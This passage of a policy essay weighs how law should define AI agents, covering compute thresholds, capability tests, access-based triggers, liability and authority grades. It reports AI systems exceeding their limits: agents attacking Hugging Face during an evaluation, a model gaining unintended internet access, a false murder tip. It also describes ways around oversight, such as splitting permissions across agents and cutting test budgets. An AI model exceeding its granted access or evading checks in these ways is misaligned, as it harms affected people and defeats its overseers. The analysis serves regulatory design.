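People write incident reports after the effect has happened, so the main weakness of an effects test, that effects are hard to know in advance, doesn't apply. The writer can state what changed, who was harmed and whether anyone has repaired the damage, without first settling whether the system had a goal or how autonomous it was.

Anthropic took 72 days to find Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip and nine more to tell the police. A law requiring a report within three days of discovery would have cut only six days from the 81-day delay. Finding the tip sooner would have helped far more, and that depends on someone reading the logs.

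An actual-effect trigger also misses control incidents that stay inside a test environment. Laboratories that train very capable models should probably report those incidents under a separate trigger. The actual-effect trigger is enough for a travel company with a booking agent.

Liability does not require a definition of an agent. Hacker and Holweg recount *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate "agent", but the tribunal treated it as part of the website. If the tribunal had decided the case on that word, the customer might have lost. When a system causes harm by influencing a person's decision, a court can consider whether the person materially relied on what the system told them.

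*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, The Regulatory Review's overview of recent scholarship, describes a proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. This too would apply equally to an agent and to a program that only predicts.

Contracts raise a different problem, because the other party needs to know in advance what an agent may agree to. Hacker and Holweg propose an "authority traffic light". The company that deploys an agent would choose a standard grade of authority and publish it, as a colour for people and as a certificate that other software can read. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, could have carried a grade that covered information and ordinary ticket sales but not special discounts, so any discount it promised would have been void. Unpublished limits wouldn't bind a customer unless she knew or should have known about them.

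They would also list transactions that no agent may conclude, or that need extra safeguards. Their examples include selling a company's core assets and making commitments above about €1 million, depending on the sector. This is close to an approval rule for irreversible effects in which a legislature judges in advance which effects are serious.

### Assessment before training or release

None of these triggers helps much with a model that is still in development. Its developer doesn't know which tools customers will connect, and a stolen or published model could be connected to anything. But the developer can estimate what the model is able to do, so a capability-based rule suits duties such as testing for dangerous skills, securing the model against theft and deciding whether to release it.

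Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as a stand-in for capability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with the 10^26 that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used to identify "controlled models". The European Commission also treats 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate language or certain kinds of images and video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

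Compute does well on most of the criteria for a trigger. A developer can calculate it before a run starts, using figures it already has, and users can't alter it with a setting. But compute tracks harm badly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it an imperfect proxy for risk and adds that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. Suppose the amount fell by two thirds each year. A capability that took 9 × 10^25 operations this year would take 10^25 two years later, and soon afterwards it would fall below the EU's threshold.

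Training has also changed. When the EU drafted its law, between 90% and 99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also gain a lot from synthetic data, later training in reasoning, and distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Rules often fail to count the compute these methods use.

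In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders evidence that compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each, and many took far less, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed those models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate how much compute the models took, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

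The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower and may still have caught many of these models, since a model below 10^26 could easily be above 10^25. The statement also covers only "most" models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes later training and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

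Laboratories are looking for a better measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own curve, but warned of drawbacks, including that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Models learn to write code, among other things, in that later stage, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly as agents.

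The results of direct capability tests depend on how much computing the tester allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model could finish it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by stopping the test at 10 million. A rule based on test scores has to set the number of tokens allowed, and raise it as computing gets cheaper.

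The EU combines a numerical threshold with judgement. The European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the size of the model and its training data, the number of business users and, in point (e), test results, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says providers of designated models must also consider agentic use when they manage risks.

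This is a sensible place for the law to use autonomy, because it describes what the model could do in somebody's product and doesn't depend on one user's settings. But the criteria apply to the model's provider. Hacker and Holweg point out that an agent built on a small, specialised model could escape these duties altogether and still present comparable risks through its tools and wide use. Only a rule about access would cover such an agent.

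### Do effects come too late?

Some people will object that for the worst risks, any trigger based on effects comes too late. If a model could help someone shut down a power grid, a report after the event would be little use. A register of permissions may not help either, because a capable enough agent can exploit a flaw to exceed them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation, so a rule that took effect at release wouldn't have covered them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's new figures cover three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is clearly stronger than anything the company has released. An assessment due at release would not yet cover any of them.

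Part of this objection confuses two kinds of effects-based rule. A rule about actual effects applies only after the system has acted, whereas a rule about granted access applies as soon as someone connects the system, before its first action. After the 2026 incidents, the laboratories themselves adopted a threshold of the second kind, based on live internet access. Anthropic switched off this access for all internal evaluations, and OpenAI reported in November that its frontier training now runs without it.

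The rest of the objection is sound. OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September because one of them gained limited internet access, so a model may have access its developers didn't intend. A model can also do serious harm with no access at all, for example by explaining to a user how to make a weapon. No definition of an agent would cover that case, and drafters shouldn't stretch one to include it. It calls for a capability-based rule alongside the rule on access, and the capability-based rule should take effect before training or internal testing rather than at release.

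### How companies could get around the triggers

A company could split a task between two agents, one that reads customers' files but can't send anything and another that sends email but can't open the files. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first passes text to the second. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse describes a similar gap in the EU's code of practice for model providers. The code acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact, where no single output is harmful, but gives no guidance on who should reduce them or how.

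The obvious remedy is to add up the permissions of all the agents that one organisation runs and that can pass messages to each other. This is compatible with the earlier advice to treat agents with separate permissions as separate systems, if each rule is used for its own purpose. The earlier rule stops a company from hiding messages between agents by calling them all one "system", and this one stops it from hiding how much access it has by dividing it among several agents. Spending limits have to count related transactions together for the same reason, since four contracts of €750,000 each stay below a €1 million limit but commit the company to €3 million.

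**Labelling writes as reads.** A hotel's tool might be named "check availability" and labelled read-only, yet hold the room for 15 minutes each time an agent calls it. Sometimes the mislabelling is fraud, but often a programmer just didn't think of the hold as a change. Whether a duty applies should therefore depend on what the hotel's database allows the tool's account to do, not on the label. An inspector can also run the tool on a copy of the database and see what changes.

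Adding a nominal approval click to a system doesn't remove registration and logging duties based on access, because a system that can move money can still do so after the click is added. It can satisfy a duty to obtain approval, however, because that duty requires a click. Hacker and Holweg suggest that autonomous agents in high-risk uses should have a fixed oversight schedule, with minimum intervals between reviews and a written record of each review's results. An inspector could at least use records that never mention a problem to choose where to plant test errors.

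Companies can also ignore the duty to register. Six of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index sent web traffic that looked like it came from an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven published stable identifying details that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could confirm where they came from. Unless such signatures become common, a regulator will find unregistered agents mostly through complaints and accidents.

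### Should the law define agents at all?

Hacker and Holweg think the EU can manage without a separate category for now. They say risk depends on use, which the AI Act's existing categories already reflect, and they see "no major urgency" for reform.

They argue that most of the danger starts in the underlying model, which has its own rules, so a second set for agents would partly duplicate them. They add that small companies that build agents on other firms' models would bear much of the cost, and that other laws already cover cybersecurity and compensation for defective products.

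Hacker and Holweg also present the opposite case. A coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world could do enormous damage, yet it fits none of the EU AI Act's high-risk categories. If many companies use the same basic agent, checking it once at the source would be cheaper than making each company check it. Writing in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Hacker and Holweg considered such "base agents" more theoretical than real, but left open the possibility of adding a category of "GPAI agents" (general-purpose AI agents) later.

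Other scholars would rely less on law and more on engineering. Desai (2026), writing with the computer scientist Mark Riedl, argues that rules made for human agents should not be imposed on software. A human agent who exceeds her authority can be punished afterwards, whereas a server can refuse a request that the software has no right to make. They consider such controls arguably stronger than legal discipline. This works well where the server's owner has set the controls properly, but legal rules are still needed for cases where nobody has.

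Kolt (2026) is less confident in the usual tools, arguing that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail against agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability for them. Visibility is hard to arrange without specifying which systems must be visible.

Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that the AI Act is a poor fit for agents. The Act assumes that regulators can draw a boundary around a system at deployment, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. Agents strain all three assumptions, and most agents aren't necessarily high-risk, so most of the Act's duties don't apply to them. Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism of rules built around discrete products also applies to a new definition of "agent",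 which would draw a boundary around yet another product. It applies less to granted access, because granted access describes a connection that a company can review whenever it changes.

The case for regulating acts and uses is strongest for liability, where a definition adds nothing, and for fields such as recruitment, where the decision matters more than the technology. It is weakest for duties that must start before anyone knows what the system will do. Before a program runs, someone has to decide whether it must keep a log, and they can't tell from the name of a use, such as "office assistant", whether the program can empty a bank account.

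Even then, the law may not need the word "agent". A statute could require logs for any software that contains an AI model and has permission to change other people's records, money or equipment. Hacker and Holweg's contract proposals similarly apply to "agentic or other electronic systems". Under a list of forbidden transactions with that wording, the sale of a company's only factory would be void whether a language model or a nightly script had agreed to it.
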